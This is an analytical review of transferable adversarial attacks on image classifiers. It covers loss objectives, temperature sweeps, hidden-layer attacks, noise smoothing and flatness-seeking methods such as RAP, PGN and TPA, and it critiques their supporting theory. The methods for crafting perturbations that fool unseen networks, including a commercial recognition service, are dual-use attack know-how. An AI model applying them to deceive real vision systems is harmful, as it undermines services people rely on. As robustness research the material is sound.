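Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, maximise only z_t, a much simpler objective that they call the logit loss. Its derivative with respect to z_t is always 1, whereas the derivative of log p_t is 1 − p_t. They tested all three objectives on 1,000 ImageNet-type images with a budget of 16/255, using momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing. The table gives some of their targeted transfer rates (%) after 20, 100 and 300 steps.

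| Objective | ResNet50 to DenseNet121 | ResNet50 to VGG16 | VGG16 to DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 |
| Poincaré and triplet | 26.7 / 53.0 / 54.7 | 18.8 / 34.2 / 34.4 | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.7 |
| Logit | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5 | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7 | 3.6 / 11.7 / 13.2 |

When attacks are transferred from ResNet50 to DenseNet121, the three objectives perform almost equally after 20 steps, when earlier researchers usually stopped. Most of the difference appears later. In a test of 100 images on Google's commercial image-recognition service, attacks built on four surrogate models produced the target label for 18 images with the logit loss and 7 with cross-entropy.

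Zhao and colleagues attribute their result to the size of the gradient. Cross-entropy's gradient vanishes, so further steps achieve little, while the logit loss has a constant gradient and can keep improving. In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) found a related pattern when they tracked 50 adversarial images on ResNet50. Under cross-entropy, the gap between the target logit and the 20 highest other logits grew quickly and then stalled, while under the logit loss it kept growing.

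### What a sign step discards

The iterated attack uses only the sign of the gradient, and sign((1 − p_t) · v) equals sign(v) for any p_t below 1, so a step at p_t = 0.9999 is as long as one at p_t = 0.5.

We can say something stronger. Define the soft margin

m = z_t − log Σ_{i≠t} exp(z_i)

which is roughly the lead of the wanted logit over its best rival. Then p_t = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), and ∇log p_t = (1 − p_t) · ∇m. So log p_t is an increasing function of m, and the two objectives have the same maximisers. An attacker who takes sign steps on log p_t follows the same path, pixel for pixel, as one who takes them on m. But m has no ceiling, and its gradient doesn't carry the vanishing factor. For this attack, saturation is a matter of how we write the objective.

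Momentum does not change the conclusion if it follows the formula of Dong and colleagues, because normalising each gradient also cancels the vanishing factor. Zhao and colleagues print that formula, and if their code follows it, the factor can't explain the rise from 42.6% to 72.5%. Their objection that the Poincaré loss's growing gradients make the steps too large also fails, because a sign step has a fixed size.

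In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) state explicitly that only the gradient's direction matters when the attack uses a sign step. Their loss is the cross-entropy minus its average over all K possible labels. The log-sum terms cancel, so the targeted version maximises the target logit minus the mean logit. They tested it in a plain iterated attack without momentum, run for 200 steps on ResNet50. The targeted transfer rate to ResNet152 was 9.9%, against 1.0% for cross-entropy, and the rate to DenseNet121 was 3.9%, against 0.5%. These rates are low, but the improvement must come from the gradient's direction because its scale is irrelevant in this attack.

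A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues also tried Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which maximises the target class's logit minus the largest other logit. Without its optional cap, this loss has a gradient of constant size with respect to the logits, but it still did consistently worse than the logit loss.

### When scale does matter

Scale comes back in as soon as the attacker adds gradients of different sizes before taking the sign.

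This can happen when momentum sums gradients without normalizing them, as in the printed algorithm of Li and colleagues. Suppose a pixel's derivative is +0.5 at the first step and −0.0001 at every step after that, because p_t has gone from 0.5 to 0.9999. With μ = 1, the sum stays positive for 5,000 steps, so the pixel's update never changes direction in any realistic attack. Li and colleagues call this freezing "noise curing", and a loss whose gradient grows would counter it.

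They also report a milder version with normalised momentum, in which successive updates still became very similar on average over ten images. Some of that similarity must come from the momentum itself, because after twenty similar gradients of equal size, a new one makes up about a twentieth of the sum, whatever loss is used.

Another case is an objective with two terms. If the attacker maximises log p_t plus λ times something else, whose gradient is r, the step follows

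∇m + [λ / (1 − p_t)] · r

The effective weight of the extra term, relative to cross-entropy, is therefore λ/(1 − p_t). With λ = 0.01 it is 0.02 at p_t = 0.5, 1 at p_t = 0.99 and 100 at p_t = 0.9999, so towards the end the attack follows the added term almost exclusively. The logit loss has no such factor, and an extra term that works well with cross-entropy may do little beside it. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) reports something similar. It adds a reward for similarity between the hidden features of the whole image and those of a random crop, and the gain was small when the main objective was the logit loss. The paper's explanation is that the logit can grow without limit while the similarity is bounded. However, the step depends on the sizes of the two gradients, and the values matter only through them.

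When an ensemble attack averages the surrogates' losses, each surrogate's gradient carries its own factor of 1 − p_t, so a surrogate at p_t = 0.9999 has a five-thousandth of the weight of one at 0.5. This might be useful, because it concentrates the attack on the networks that still resist it. Averaging the logits first, as Dong and colleagues preferred, gives all the surrogates one common factor, which disappears when the attacker takes the sign of the gradient.

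Finally, rounding can remove part of the cross-entropy gradient. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 − p_t rounds to zero once p_t is within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1, which with two classes requires the target logit to lead by about 17. The attack then stops raising the target logit and only lowers the others. Weng and colleagues give a lead of 10 as an example of where cross-entropy stalls, so rounding is probably not the usual cause.

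### The direction changes with the temperature

If direction is what counts, the losses differ in how they weight the rivals. A temperature τ makes this easy to see. Divide all logits by τ before the softmax, and the gradient of the new objective points along

∇z_t − Σ_{i≠t} q_i(τ) ∇z_i

where q_i(τ) is proportional to exp(z_i/τ). Take three rivals with logits 5, 3 and 1. At τ = 1 their weights are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at τ = 5 they are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. As τ goes to 0, all the weight moves to the top rival, and the direction becomes that of Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. As τ grows, the weights become equal, which gives the loss of Zhang, Benz and colleagues.

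The logit loss gives nearly the same gradient direction as cross-entropy at a high temperature τ. Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that a network's logits almost always sum to about zero. If the sum barely changes with the input, the gradient of the mean logit is close to zero, and subtracting it from the target logit's gradient makes little difference. Weng and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the weights of the last layer, and in their tests on ResNet50, the results at τ = 100 were close to those of the logit loss.

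Their temperature sweep is the most informative experiment in this group. These are its targeted transfer rates (%) to DenseNet121 after 300 steps, published in 2023.

| Temperature | ResNet50 surrogate | VGG16 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 (ordinary cross-entropy) | 42.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 67.7 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 77.8 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 77.0 | 11.7 |
| 20 | 74.3 | 13.8 |
| Logit loss | 71.8 | 13.9 |

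On ResNet50 a moderate temperature beat the logit loss, so ignoring the other classes completely isn't the best choice there. On VGG16 the attack seems to need nearly equal weights. To avoid choosing τ by hand, Weng and colleagues also tried setting it at each step to the gap between the two highest logits. This gave success rates of 76.5% from ResNet50 and 14.5% from VGG16, but it did badly when the network gave the target class a very low probability.

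They describe this as keeping the lead from saturating. With normalised momentum and sign steps, a higher temperature can help only by changing the weights. If their code accumulates raw gradients, the gradient scale also contributes, and the temperature sweep can't separate the two effects. A clean test would run the same attack on log p_t and on m, whose gradients differ only in scale.

Researchers still disagree about how much an attack should suppress competing labels. Zhao and colleagues think suppressing them is unnecessary and may hinder the attack. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) cites 2023 work arguing that an attack should instead suppress every high-confidence label, not just the original one.

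Which loss transfers better may depend on the target class. When Zhao and colleagues targeted the class that the surrogate already ranked second, cross-entropy had a success rate of 89.9% and the logit loss 83.8%. For the class ranked last, the rates were 25.1% and 52.8%. But when Weng and colleagues reran the comparison for the second-ranked class, cross-entropy reached only 77.4%, below the logit loss at 83.7%. The logit results are nearly the same in both papers but the cross-entropy results differ, so I would not rely on cross-entropy's advantage for the second-ranked class.

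For untargeted attacks, the choice of loss seems to matter much less. In the plain iterated attack from ResNet50 to DenseNet121, Zhang, Benz and colleagues got a transfer rate of 75.8% with their loss and 75.4% with cross-entropy. Their loss did push the true class further down the target's ranking of 1,000 classes, to 72nd on average instead of 34th, but most of the extra drop was on images that the target already misclassified.

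### Objectives on hidden layers

Some attacks define the objective on a hidden layer instead of the output. Let f(x) be the surrogate's activations at that layer and J the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the input. Any objective that depends on the input only through this layer has the input gradient Jᵀc, where c is the objective's gradient with respect to f(x). With cross-entropy, c is backpropagated through the layers above and changes at every step. The feature-level attacks below choose c in other ways and often keep it fixed throughout the attack.

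The intermediate-level attack starts from an ordinary adversarial example x + δ₀ and computes the change it causes in the layer's activations, d = f(x + δ₀) − f(x). It then sets c = d and maximises d · [f(x + δ) − f(x)], which pushes the activations as far as possible along d.

The feature-importance-aware attack weights each activation in the layer by the gradient of the surrogate's output with respect to that activation, averaged over many randomly masked copies of the clean image. Averaging over masks should suppress the parts of the gradient that are specific to one view of the image. The attack then lowers the weighted sum of the activations, so c is the negative of the weights.

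Both depend on the premise that different networks learn similar features in their earlier layers, or at least rely on the same important ones. Suppose the premise holds perfectly, and the target has exactly the same lower layers as the surrogate. Write c_T for the derivatives of the target's loss with respect to the shared layer. A small step along Jᵀc then changes the target's loss in proportion to

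cᵀ J Jᵀ c_T

This can't be negative if c = c_T, but it can be for other choices of c. Even identical features therefore don't guarantee transfer, because the target's upper layers also have to respond to the change in the right way.

Benchmark results from Wang and colleagues give the premise mixed support. They made untargeted examples on ResNet50 with ten steps and used momentum throughout. The transfer rates (%) are:

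| Objective | VGG16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| Intermediate-level | 68.7 | 33.4 | 12.8 | 32.1 |
| Feature-importance-aware | 71.2 | 40.2 | 12.6 | 33.1 |
| Blackbox feature-driven | 94.1 | 84.8 | 52.7 | 82.3 |

ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and have quite different early layers from ResNet50. The first two feature-level attacks helped on VGG16, another convolutional network, and slightly hurt on ViT, as we would expect if only similar networks shared the features. But the attack in the last row, which also targets hidden features of ResNet50, transferred far better even to the transformers. It computes the weights from images along an attack path and treats positive and negative features separately. The table doesn't show whether the networks share more than the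 older attacks exploited or the new weights help for some other reason.

The case for attacking hidden layers is weaker for targeted attacks. When targeted, the blackbox feature-driven attack fooled ResNet50 itself only 24.8% of the time and averaged 3.7% on the other seven ordinary networks. This makes sense because damaging the features of the true class doesn't build the features of the target class.

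*Towards Simple Yet Effective Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* notes that one method had beaten output-level attacks by a large margin but required training extra classifiers on hidden layers for every target class. Attacks with better output losses then overtook it. With no limit on perturbation size, Zhao and colleagues reached an 84.1% success rate transferring from ResNet50 to DenseNet121 with the logit loss, compared with 65.8% for a method that uses hidden-layer classifiers.

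Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that targeted attacks on intermediate representations consistently beat those on logits. Their results don't support "consistently". When I average their success rates over the seven ordinary networks other than the surrogate, fine-tuning in feature space gets 9.2% and the logit loss 14.6%. One method reaches 47.6% by randomly mixing the features of clean images into those of the adversarial one, but this amounts to attacking many altered copies of the surrogate, so it is little evidence about which objective is best.

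### From the surrogate to the target

The saturation argument shows only that, under some update rules, one objective keeps increasing on the surrogate where another stalls. In the benchmark, the objective that did better on the surrogate did worse on the other networks. The Poincaré and triplet loss got the wanted label from the surrogate on every image but averaged 6.4% on the seven other networks, while the logit loss got it from the surrogate on only 57.2% of the images but averaged 14.6% on the others. The logit loss may have missed so often on the surrogate because maximising z_t does not stop another class's logit from rising too.

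Zhao and colleagues also offer a reason why the logit direction should suit other networks. When they removed the perturbation budget, the perturbations came to show recognisable patterns of the wanted class, and they infer that targeted transfer relies on features that most networks learn. This assumes that the target network has learned those features, which is plausible if it was trained on the same photographs.

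Replacing cross-entropy with the logit loss adds back r = Σ_{i≠t} q_i ∇z_i, the weighted sum of the rival classes' logit gradients. This normally gives up some of the margin on the surrogate, but it helps on the target model, at least when the amount of r added is small, if r passes the alignment test against that model's gradient. The papers that proposed these losses support them with transfer rates and with logits and gradient sizes on the surrogate, rather than with the cosines that the test compares.

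## Smoothing the loss and seeking flat regions

Cross-entropy, the logit loss and the feature-level losses depend on the surrogate's response at one point, the adversarial example. An attacker can instead seek a high loss throughout a neighbourhood of that point, either by averaging the loss over random noise or by penalising examples around which the loss drops quickly. The intuition is that an example in a broad region of high loss should still fool a slightly different model.

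### Averaging over noise

Let ξ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. The smoothed loss at a point z is

L_σ(z) = E_ξ[L_S(z + ξ)]

We can split any well-behaved loss into waves and see what the noise does to each. For one wave of frequency ω,

E_ξ[sin(ω(z + ξ))] = exp(−σ²ω²/2) · sin(ωz)

Slow waves pass almost unchanged and fast ones nearly vanish. For an image, ω is a vector, and its length replaces ω in the exponent.

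Suppose that along some direction the surrogate's loss is sin(z) + 0.3 sin(20z), and that the target's loss has the same sin(z) plus a fast wave of its own. The surrogate's fast wave has a small amplitude, but its gradient swings between −6 and 6, while the shared gradient stays between −1 and 1. The surrogate's raw gradient therefore has the same sign as the shared gradient at only about 53% of points, close to chance. Gaussian smoothing with σ = 0.15 multiplies the fast wave by exp(−4.5), or 0.011, and the slow one by 0.989. The fast wave's gradient then has an amplitude of about 0.07 and the shared gradient 0.99, so the signs match at about 99% of points.

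Smoothing works here only because the part that differs between the models has the higher frequency. If the models shared 0.3 sin(20z) and differed in the slow wave, the same smoothing would remove the part that transfers. An attacker can't determine which case applies from the surrogate alone.

The variance-reduced attack in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* replaces the gradient at each step with the average gradient over m noisy copies of the current image. The reasoning is that accurate models should have similar loss surfaces on a large scale, so the part of the surrogate's gradient that does not transfer is its fine-grained noise. In the 2018 paper's test on 5,000 images and two pairs of networks, the smoothed surrogate gradient had a higher cosine similarity with the target's gradient than the raw one did. Few papers on attack objectives measure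 gradient alignment directly.

Smoothing also raised transfer rates. When both attacks used 100 gradient computations and a budget of 15/255, the rate from DenseNet121 to ResNet152 rose from 50.1% to 80.6%, and the rate from VGG13 to ResNet152 rose from 14.3% to 33.5%. On CIFAR-10, though, smoothing hardly helped when the surrogate was LeNet, a small network with 76.9% accuracy, whose transfer rate to a ResNet rose only from 30.8% to 31.7%. This is probably because LeNet had learned the data poorly, so its decision boundary differed from those of accurate networks on a large scale, which smoothing can't correct.

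The best noise width was about 15/255 for a ResNet18 surrogate and 20/255 for DenseNet161. According to the formula, noise of width 15/255 halves the amplitude of a wave with a Euclidean wavelength of about 80/255 and keeps 95% of the amplitude when the wavelength is 300/255. A perturbation that uses the whole budget of 15/255 on a 224 by 224 image has a Euclidean length of about 5,800/255, so the noise removes only waves much shorter than the distance the attack covers.

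An attack also can't compute the average exactly. With 20 noisy copies, the fast wave in the worked case leaves a random error of about 0.95 in the gradient, nearly as large as the shared gradient. Reducing the error to 0.07 would take about 4,000 copies. In the 2018 tests, more copies gave higher transfer rates at every budget.

### Measures of flatness

Write z = x + δ for the adversarial example and ρ for the radius of the neighbourhood around it. Researchers use several definitions of flatness, and each really measures sharpness, so smaller values mean a flatter region:

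- Worst case: D(z) = max over ‖s‖ ≤ ρ of [L_S(z) − L_S(z + s)], the largest drop in the neighbourhood.
- Gradient norm: G(z) = ρ · max over ‖s‖ ≤ ρ of ‖∇L_S(z + s)‖, the steepest slope times the radius.
- Average: A(z) = E_s[L_S(z) − L_S(z + s)], the mean drop over random s in the neighbourhood. Some papers average the absolute change instead.

With Euclidean distances, A ≤ D ≤ G, because an average can't exceed the maximum and the loss can't fall by more than ρ times the steepest slope over a distance ρ. At the top of a peak with loss 10 − 100s², a radius of 0.1 gives A = 0.33, D = 1 and G = 2.

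In many dimensions, the average and the worst case can differ greatly. If the loss curves down in only one of d directions and is flat in the rest, A is smaller than D by a factor of d + 2, which is about 150,000 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Ge and colleagues illustrate flatness by plotting the loss along two random directions, as many papers do. These plots show roughly the average flatness and would almost certainly miss a few very sharp directions.

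*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* argues that attacks which limit the gradient norm can end up in "flat-yet-sharp" areas, where a flat patch lies next to a steep drop. If an attack limited G, the largest gradient in the neighbourhood, then D ≤ G would rule out a steep drop inside it. The problem can arise only because the attack checks a few sampled points, or because the drop lies outside the radius. The paper proposes penalising a weighted mean of D and G, but D never exceeds that mean, so the paper's own bound would be tighter with D alone.

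### Attacks that look for flat regions

Reverse adversarial perturbation, or RAP, comes from *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022). It subtracts the worst-case drop from the loss. L_S(z) − D(z) is simply the lowest loss in the neighbourhood, so the objective is

maximise [min over ‖s‖∞ ≤ ρ of L_S(x + δ + s)] over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attack takes 400 steps:

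1. For the first 100 steps, run the ordinary iterated attack.
2. After that, start each step with s = 0 and take ten sign steps on s that lower the surrogate's loss, clipping s to the radius ρ.
3. Compute the gradient at x + δ + s, move δ along its sign, and clip δ to the budget.

In most of the experiments, ρ was 16/255, the same as the budget. At that radius, the objective can't work if the inner search is exact, because the search can choose s = −δ, which restores the clean image. The lowest loss in the neighbourhood therefore never exceeds the clean image's loss, so RAP's success must come from the imperfect inner search and the points at which it makes the attack compute gradients. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) also criticizes the inner search, arguing that raising the loss in the sharpest direction does not flatten the surface effectively.

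Ge and colleagues' attack from 2023, penalising gradient norm (PGN), subtracts λ‖∇L_S‖ from the loss. The gradient of that penalty involves the Hessian, which is expensive, but the attack needs only the Hessian times one vector. Let g be the gradient at a point and v = −g/‖g‖ the downhill direction. The gradient of the penalised loss is g + λHv, and a finite difference gives Hv ≈ [∇L_S(z + αv) − g]/α. Substituting,

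∇(L_S − λ‖∇L_S‖) ≈ (1 − w) · g + w · ∇L_S(z + αv), with w = λ/α

PGN sets w = 0.5, so it averages the gradient at a point with the gradient a short way downhill. With w = 1 it would use only the downhill gradient and would resemble a one-step version of RAP. In each of its ten iterations, PGN samples 20 random points whose pixel values are all within 48/255 of the current example's, computes both gradients for each point, and averages all 40. It then uses this average in a momentum update, followed by a sign step.

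The finite-difference approximation transfers almost as well as the exact Hessian and is much faster. Without momentum, the transfer rate from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 was 27.8% for the plain attack, 39.2% with the exact Hessian and 37.9% with the approximation. These took 52, 470 and 96 seconds per 1,000 images, respectively. Both penalised versions also compute gradients at a random neighbour of the example, so part of their gain may come from ordinary smoothing. But the penalty itself seems to help, because transfer improved as Ge and colleagues raised w, up to a peak at 0.5.

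Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, maximised the mean loss over random neighbours minus a multiple of its standard deviation. For a small box of radius r, the standard deviation is about ‖∇L_S‖ · r/√3, so this penalty is nearly the one PGN uses. In a 2025 revision they replaced the objective with maximin expected flatness:

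maximise [min over ‖c − z‖∞ ≤ 2ε of E(L_S(c + u))] over all allowed z, with every entry of u uniform within ±0.15ε

It looks for the worst small patch in a large neighbourhood and raises the average loss there. Each iteration of the attack goes as follows:

1. Draw 20 random points within 2ε of the current example.
2. Move each point by 0.15ε along the sign of a stored vector, built from gradients of earlier iterations.
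3. Compute one gradient at each moved point and update the stored vectors.
4. Average the normalised gradients, add momentum and take a sign step.

The algorithm reverses the order in the objective, averaging over the large neighbourhood and making only a small adjustment to each point. The printed formula sets the stored vector to the newest normalised gradient minus 0.9 times the old vector, so if the gradients kept the same direction, the points would move uphill rather than towards the worst case. Qiu and colleagues had found in 2024 that a plain downhill step gave worse transfer than a step along the difference between the last two gradients.

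The table gives transfer rates (%) measured by three groups, using an Inception-v3 surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The figure before each slash is for an ordinary Inception-v4, and the figure after it is for an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained on adversarial examples from several models. The gradient counts were calculated from the published settings.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Ge and colleagues, 2023 | *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, 2025 | Qiu and colleagues, 2025 |
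|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 10 | 51.0 / 10.9 | – | 51.2 / 11.2 |
| RAP | about 3,400 | 84.5 / 31.9 | 80.6 / 8.3 | 75.4 / 7.9 |
| PGN | 400 | 90.6 / 45.3 | 90.5 / 46.2 | 88.4 / 41.6 |
| Conditional sampling (2024) | 200 | – | 82.5 / 35.1 | – |
| Maximin, 10 steps | 200 | – | – | 89.4 / 45.4 |
| Maximin, 20 steps | 400 | – | – | 96.5 / 47.9 |
| Adversarial Flatness Attack | 800 | – | 95.2 / 50.9 | – |

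The groups' results for PGN agree to within a few points, but their results for RAP on the robust target do not: the rate is 31.9% in one paper and about 8% in the other two, despite nearly identical settings. Qiu and colleagues report that conditional sampling beats PGN with half the computation, while *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* found conditional sampling clearly worse. Small differences between these attacks therefore don't mean much, but the gain over plain momentum is large in both papers that measured it.

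That gain may come from smoothing. PGN and the maximin attack both average gradients over random points in a box. The maximin attack samples uniformly within ±32/255, which gives a standard deviation of 18/255, within the range of the best Gaussian widths from 2018. The Adversarial Flatness Attack, from *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, is the clearest case. At each sampled point, it adds up gradients from four nearby points and a flatness term with a coefficient of about 0.003. With the printed settings, the flatness term changes the weight of each gradient by less than 0.2%, so the attack is almost exactly a plain average. Apart from the flatness term, the original objective contained only one of the four gradients. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* added the other three after the average gradient of the penalised objective changed sign late in the attack, and transfer rates rose considerably.

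### If the target were a shifted surrogate

The usual argument for flat maxima pictures the target's loss surface as the surrogate's, moved slightly sideways. Suppose L_T(z) = L_S(z + s) for some fixed shift s. The loss that the attacker forfeits on the target is

L_S(z) − L_T(z) = L_S(z) − L_S(z + s) ≤ D(z), with the radius ρ = ‖s‖

A peak of height 10 with curvature 200 has loss 10 − 100s² at distance s from its top, and a peak of height 8 with curvature 4 has loss 8 − 2s². If the target's peaks are shifted by 0.3 from the surrogate's, an adversarial example at the top of the surrogate's sharper peak has a loss of 1.0 on the target, while one at the top of the flatter peak has a loss of 7.82. An attacker who cares about the target should therefore choose the flatter peak, even though its surrogate loss is two units lower.

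The argument also explains smoothing and worst-case flatness as answers to the same problem under different assumptions about the shift s. If the attacker knows only that s is no longer than ρ, RAP's objective is the highest loss the attacker can guarantee on the target. If s is random and Gaussian, the expected loss on the target is exactly the smoothed loss L_σ.

Which peak is better depends on the size of the shift, s. In the example, the two peaks do equally well at a shift of 1/7, and the sharp one is better below that. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) similarly argues that an attack must preserve the height of a maximum as well as its flatness. But how much height to give up for flatness depends on s, which the attacker doesn't know.

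The argument's weak point is its premise that the target's loss surface is the surrogate's moved by a fixed shift in pixel space. This would mean that the target treats every image exactly as the surrogate treats the same image with one faint pattern added, and there is no obvious reason why two networks with different weights, let alone different architectures, should be related in this way. A shift would also leave the height and curvature of every peak unchanged, so attacks should transfer about equally well in both directions. In the 2018 experiments with the ordinary iterated attack, the transfer rate was 58.7% from DenseNet121 to VGG13 but only 15.9% from VGG13 to DenseNet121.

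We could relax the premise by letting the shift differ from point to point. The target's loss at z must then match the surrogate's loss somewhere within ρ of z, and the guarantee L_T(z) ≥ min L_S(z + s) still holds. This premise is much easier to satisfy when ρ is large. However, a white-box attack with a budget of 16/255 can usually push an image to any label, including the correct one. So almost any adversarial example has a point within 16/255 where the surrogate's loss is close to zero, and with ρ = 16/255 the guaranteed loss is also close to zero. With a small ρ the guarantee is useful, but the premise is probably false. Any version of the argument that covers real pairs of models needs some further limit on how they differ.

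### Flat inputs, smooth models and flat weights

Flatness in input space is a property of a point on one model's loss surface, so the attacker can change it by choosing a different δ. Smoothness, which means that the gradient changes slowly as the input changes, is a property of the model. A smooth loss can still be steep. For example, a loss that is linear in the input is perfectly smooth, but if its slope is 20, it drops by 2 when the input moves 0.1 downhill. Flatness can also refer to the network's weights, where it describes how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly and the images stay the same.

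Adversarial examples can transfer better from a surrogate whose weights lie in a flat region of the loss. They were already known to transfer best when the surrogate's training stops early. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, cutting the learning rate tenfold after 50 epochs and again after 100. Transfer peaked just after each cut, when sharpness in weight space dropped, and then declined as training continued. Early stopping helped just as much for surrogates trained on images altered to contain mostly brittle features. A common explanation for the benefit of early stopping, that networks learn robust features before brittle ones, doesn't predict this.

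They then trained surrogates with optimisers designed to find flat weights. Adversarial examples from surrogates trained using sharpness-aware minimisation with an unusually large neighbourhood transferred up to 28.8 percentage points better than those from early-stopped surrogates. This method worked best combined with RAP, so flat weights and flat inputs seem to help in different ways. Flat weights might help partly through gradient alignment, since sharpness-aware training also raised the gradient cosine in the CIFAR-10 measurements of Zhang, Hu and colleagues.

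Flatness can also appear in attacks that don't look for it. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, found that ordinary gradient attacks tend to move images out of sharp regions into large, flat ones where the network is confidently wrong. They measure sharpness in the weights w of the network's last layer, at a single input:

κ = ‖w‖² · Σ_j p_j(1 − p_j) · Σ_i φ_i²

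Here p_j are the predicted probabilities and φ_i are the activations that feed the last layer. The middle factor shrinks as the network becomes confident in any class, right or wrong. With two classes, it is 0.5 when they are equally likely and 0.0002 when one has a probability of 0.9999.

κ measures curvature, though, whereas the gradient norm that PGN penalises measures slope. In an untargeted attack the cross-entropy gradient doesn't vanish as the network becomes confidently wrong, so the loss surface there can be an almost straight slope, with very little curvature and plenty of gradient. An adversarial example may therefore be flat by κ and sharp by the standards of RAP and PGN. Walter and colleagues studied robustness and not transfer, but their result does show that low curvature on its own is no sign of an unusual attack.

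### The missing link

The researchers behind these attacks are fairly open about gaps in the theory. Ge and colleagues write in their limitations section that "there is still a lack of theoretical analysis" connecting flatness to transfer. Zheng and colleagues describe the relationship as "assumed" in RAP, and their own bound includes a sharpness penalty as well as a term for model differences. In their 2025 revision, Qiu and colleagues criticize earlier attacks for adopting flatness measures heuristically. They also reject earlier theoretical work that found flatness to matter little, on the grounds that it considered only first-order terms, and offer a theorem to fill the gap.

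The theorem uses Taylor expansions of both models' losses around the clean image x to bound the size of the transfer gap by a sum over orders n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each term is ‖δ‖ⁿ/n! times the sum of three quantities: how much the surrogate's n-th derivative varies around x, how much the target's does, and how far the two models' n-th derivatives differ on average. The n = 0 derivative is the loss itself. Because the attacker controls only the surrogate, Qiu and colleagues conclude that the attacker should make the surrogate's loss flat. They also conclude that the n = 0 term matters most because ‖δ‖ is small.

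But the theorem measures flatness around the clean image, while the attack seeks flatness around the adversarial example. None of the three quantities depends on δ, so two perturbations of the same size get the same bound even if the loss is flat around one and sharply peaked around the other. A surrogate whose loss varies very little around x would also be hard to attack.

The claim about n = 0 is also wrong. The n = 0 term of the series is the difference between the two models' losses on the clean image, which is close to zero when both models are accurate and confident. A loss gap of several units on the adversarial example must come from the higher-order terms, beginning with the difference between the two gradients. The attacker can't reduce that difference by choosing a flatter δ, because both gradients are taken at the clean image and don't depend on δ.

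## A gradient-and-curvature bound, checked step by step

Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), unlike Qiu and colleagues, bound the transfer gap using the slope and curvature of the surrogate's loss at the adversarial example itself. Their paper, *Transferability Bound Theory*, appeared at NeurIPS in 2024. They conclude from the curvature term that flat adversarial examples do not necessarily transfer better, and they build an attack meant to control both terms. The attack transfers well, but the proof contains several errors, and correcting one of them removes the curvature term.

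### The theorem

As before, z = x + δ is the adversarial example. Write Δ(z) = L_T(z) − L_S(z) for the transfer gap with its sign reversed. Fan and colleagues treat natural images as draws from a probability density p(x) and assume the following:

1. The density never exceeds a constant B₁.
2. The norm of its gradient never exceeds a constant B₂.
3. An adversarial example is no more likely to occur naturally than its clean image: p(x + δ) ≤ p(x).
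4. The target's loss on the adversarial example is at most the surrogate's.
5. The surrogate resembles a ResNet, with linear layers followed by ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero.

Their theorem then states that, for small δ,

E[Δ(z)²] ≤ E[Δ(x)² + C‖δ‖² ‖∇Δ(x)‖²]

 + (1 + C) · E[‖δ‖² ‖∇L_S(z)‖²]

 + 2 · E[‖δ‖² Σ_i |∂²L_S(z)/∂z_i²|]

Here E averages over natural images and C = B₁/(B₁ + B₂‖δ‖). The top line measures how much the two models differ on clean images, in loss and in gradient. The middle line contains the surrogate's slope at the adversarial example, and the bottom line its curvature, summed over pixel values. Calling the whole right-hand side K, they add a guarantee for the target's loss:

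L_T(z)² ≥ |L_S(z)² − K|

The attacker can't change how the models differ on clean images. Fan and colleagues expect that difference to be small, because both models should classify those images well. The attacker can change the slope and the curvature, but an attack that minimises only the slope may end at a point with high curvature.

They illustrate this with the function sin(x²). Its slope is zero at x = 0 and x ≈ 1.25, where the absolute slope and absolute curvature add up to 2 and 6.3, respectively. The sum is smallest at x ≈ 0.81, where the curvature is zero and the slope, and therefore the sum, is 1.28. Minimising the slope alone therefore misses the minimum of the sum.

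### The attack and its results

Computing the curvature of a large network is expensive, so Fan and colleagues penalise the average slope in a neighbourhood instead. Their Theoretically Provable Attack, or TPA, solves

maximise L_S(x + δ) − λ · E_u ‖∇L_S(x + δ + u)‖ over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where each entry of u is uniform within ±h. They argue that if the slope is near zero throughout the neighbourhood, it can't be changing much, so the curvature must be small too. This is true only on average. The function 0.00001 · sin(1000z) never has a slope above 0.01, yet its curvature reaches 10. If the slope stays below G over an interval of half-width h, the average second derivative over that interval is at most G/h, but its value at the adversarial example can be much larger.

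TPA approximates the gradient of the penalty by a finite difference, as PGN does. Each step needs one gradient at the example and two for each of ten random neighbours. Over 20 steps this comes to 420 gradients per image, compared with 20 for the momentum attack.

Fan and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 random ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates (%) from a ResNet50 surrogate. Block shuffling is an input-transformation attack that shuffles and rotates parts of the image.

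| Attack | DenseNet121 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | ViT, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 87.9 | 43.1 | 55.9 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| RAP | 95.0 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 51.0 | 7.3 |
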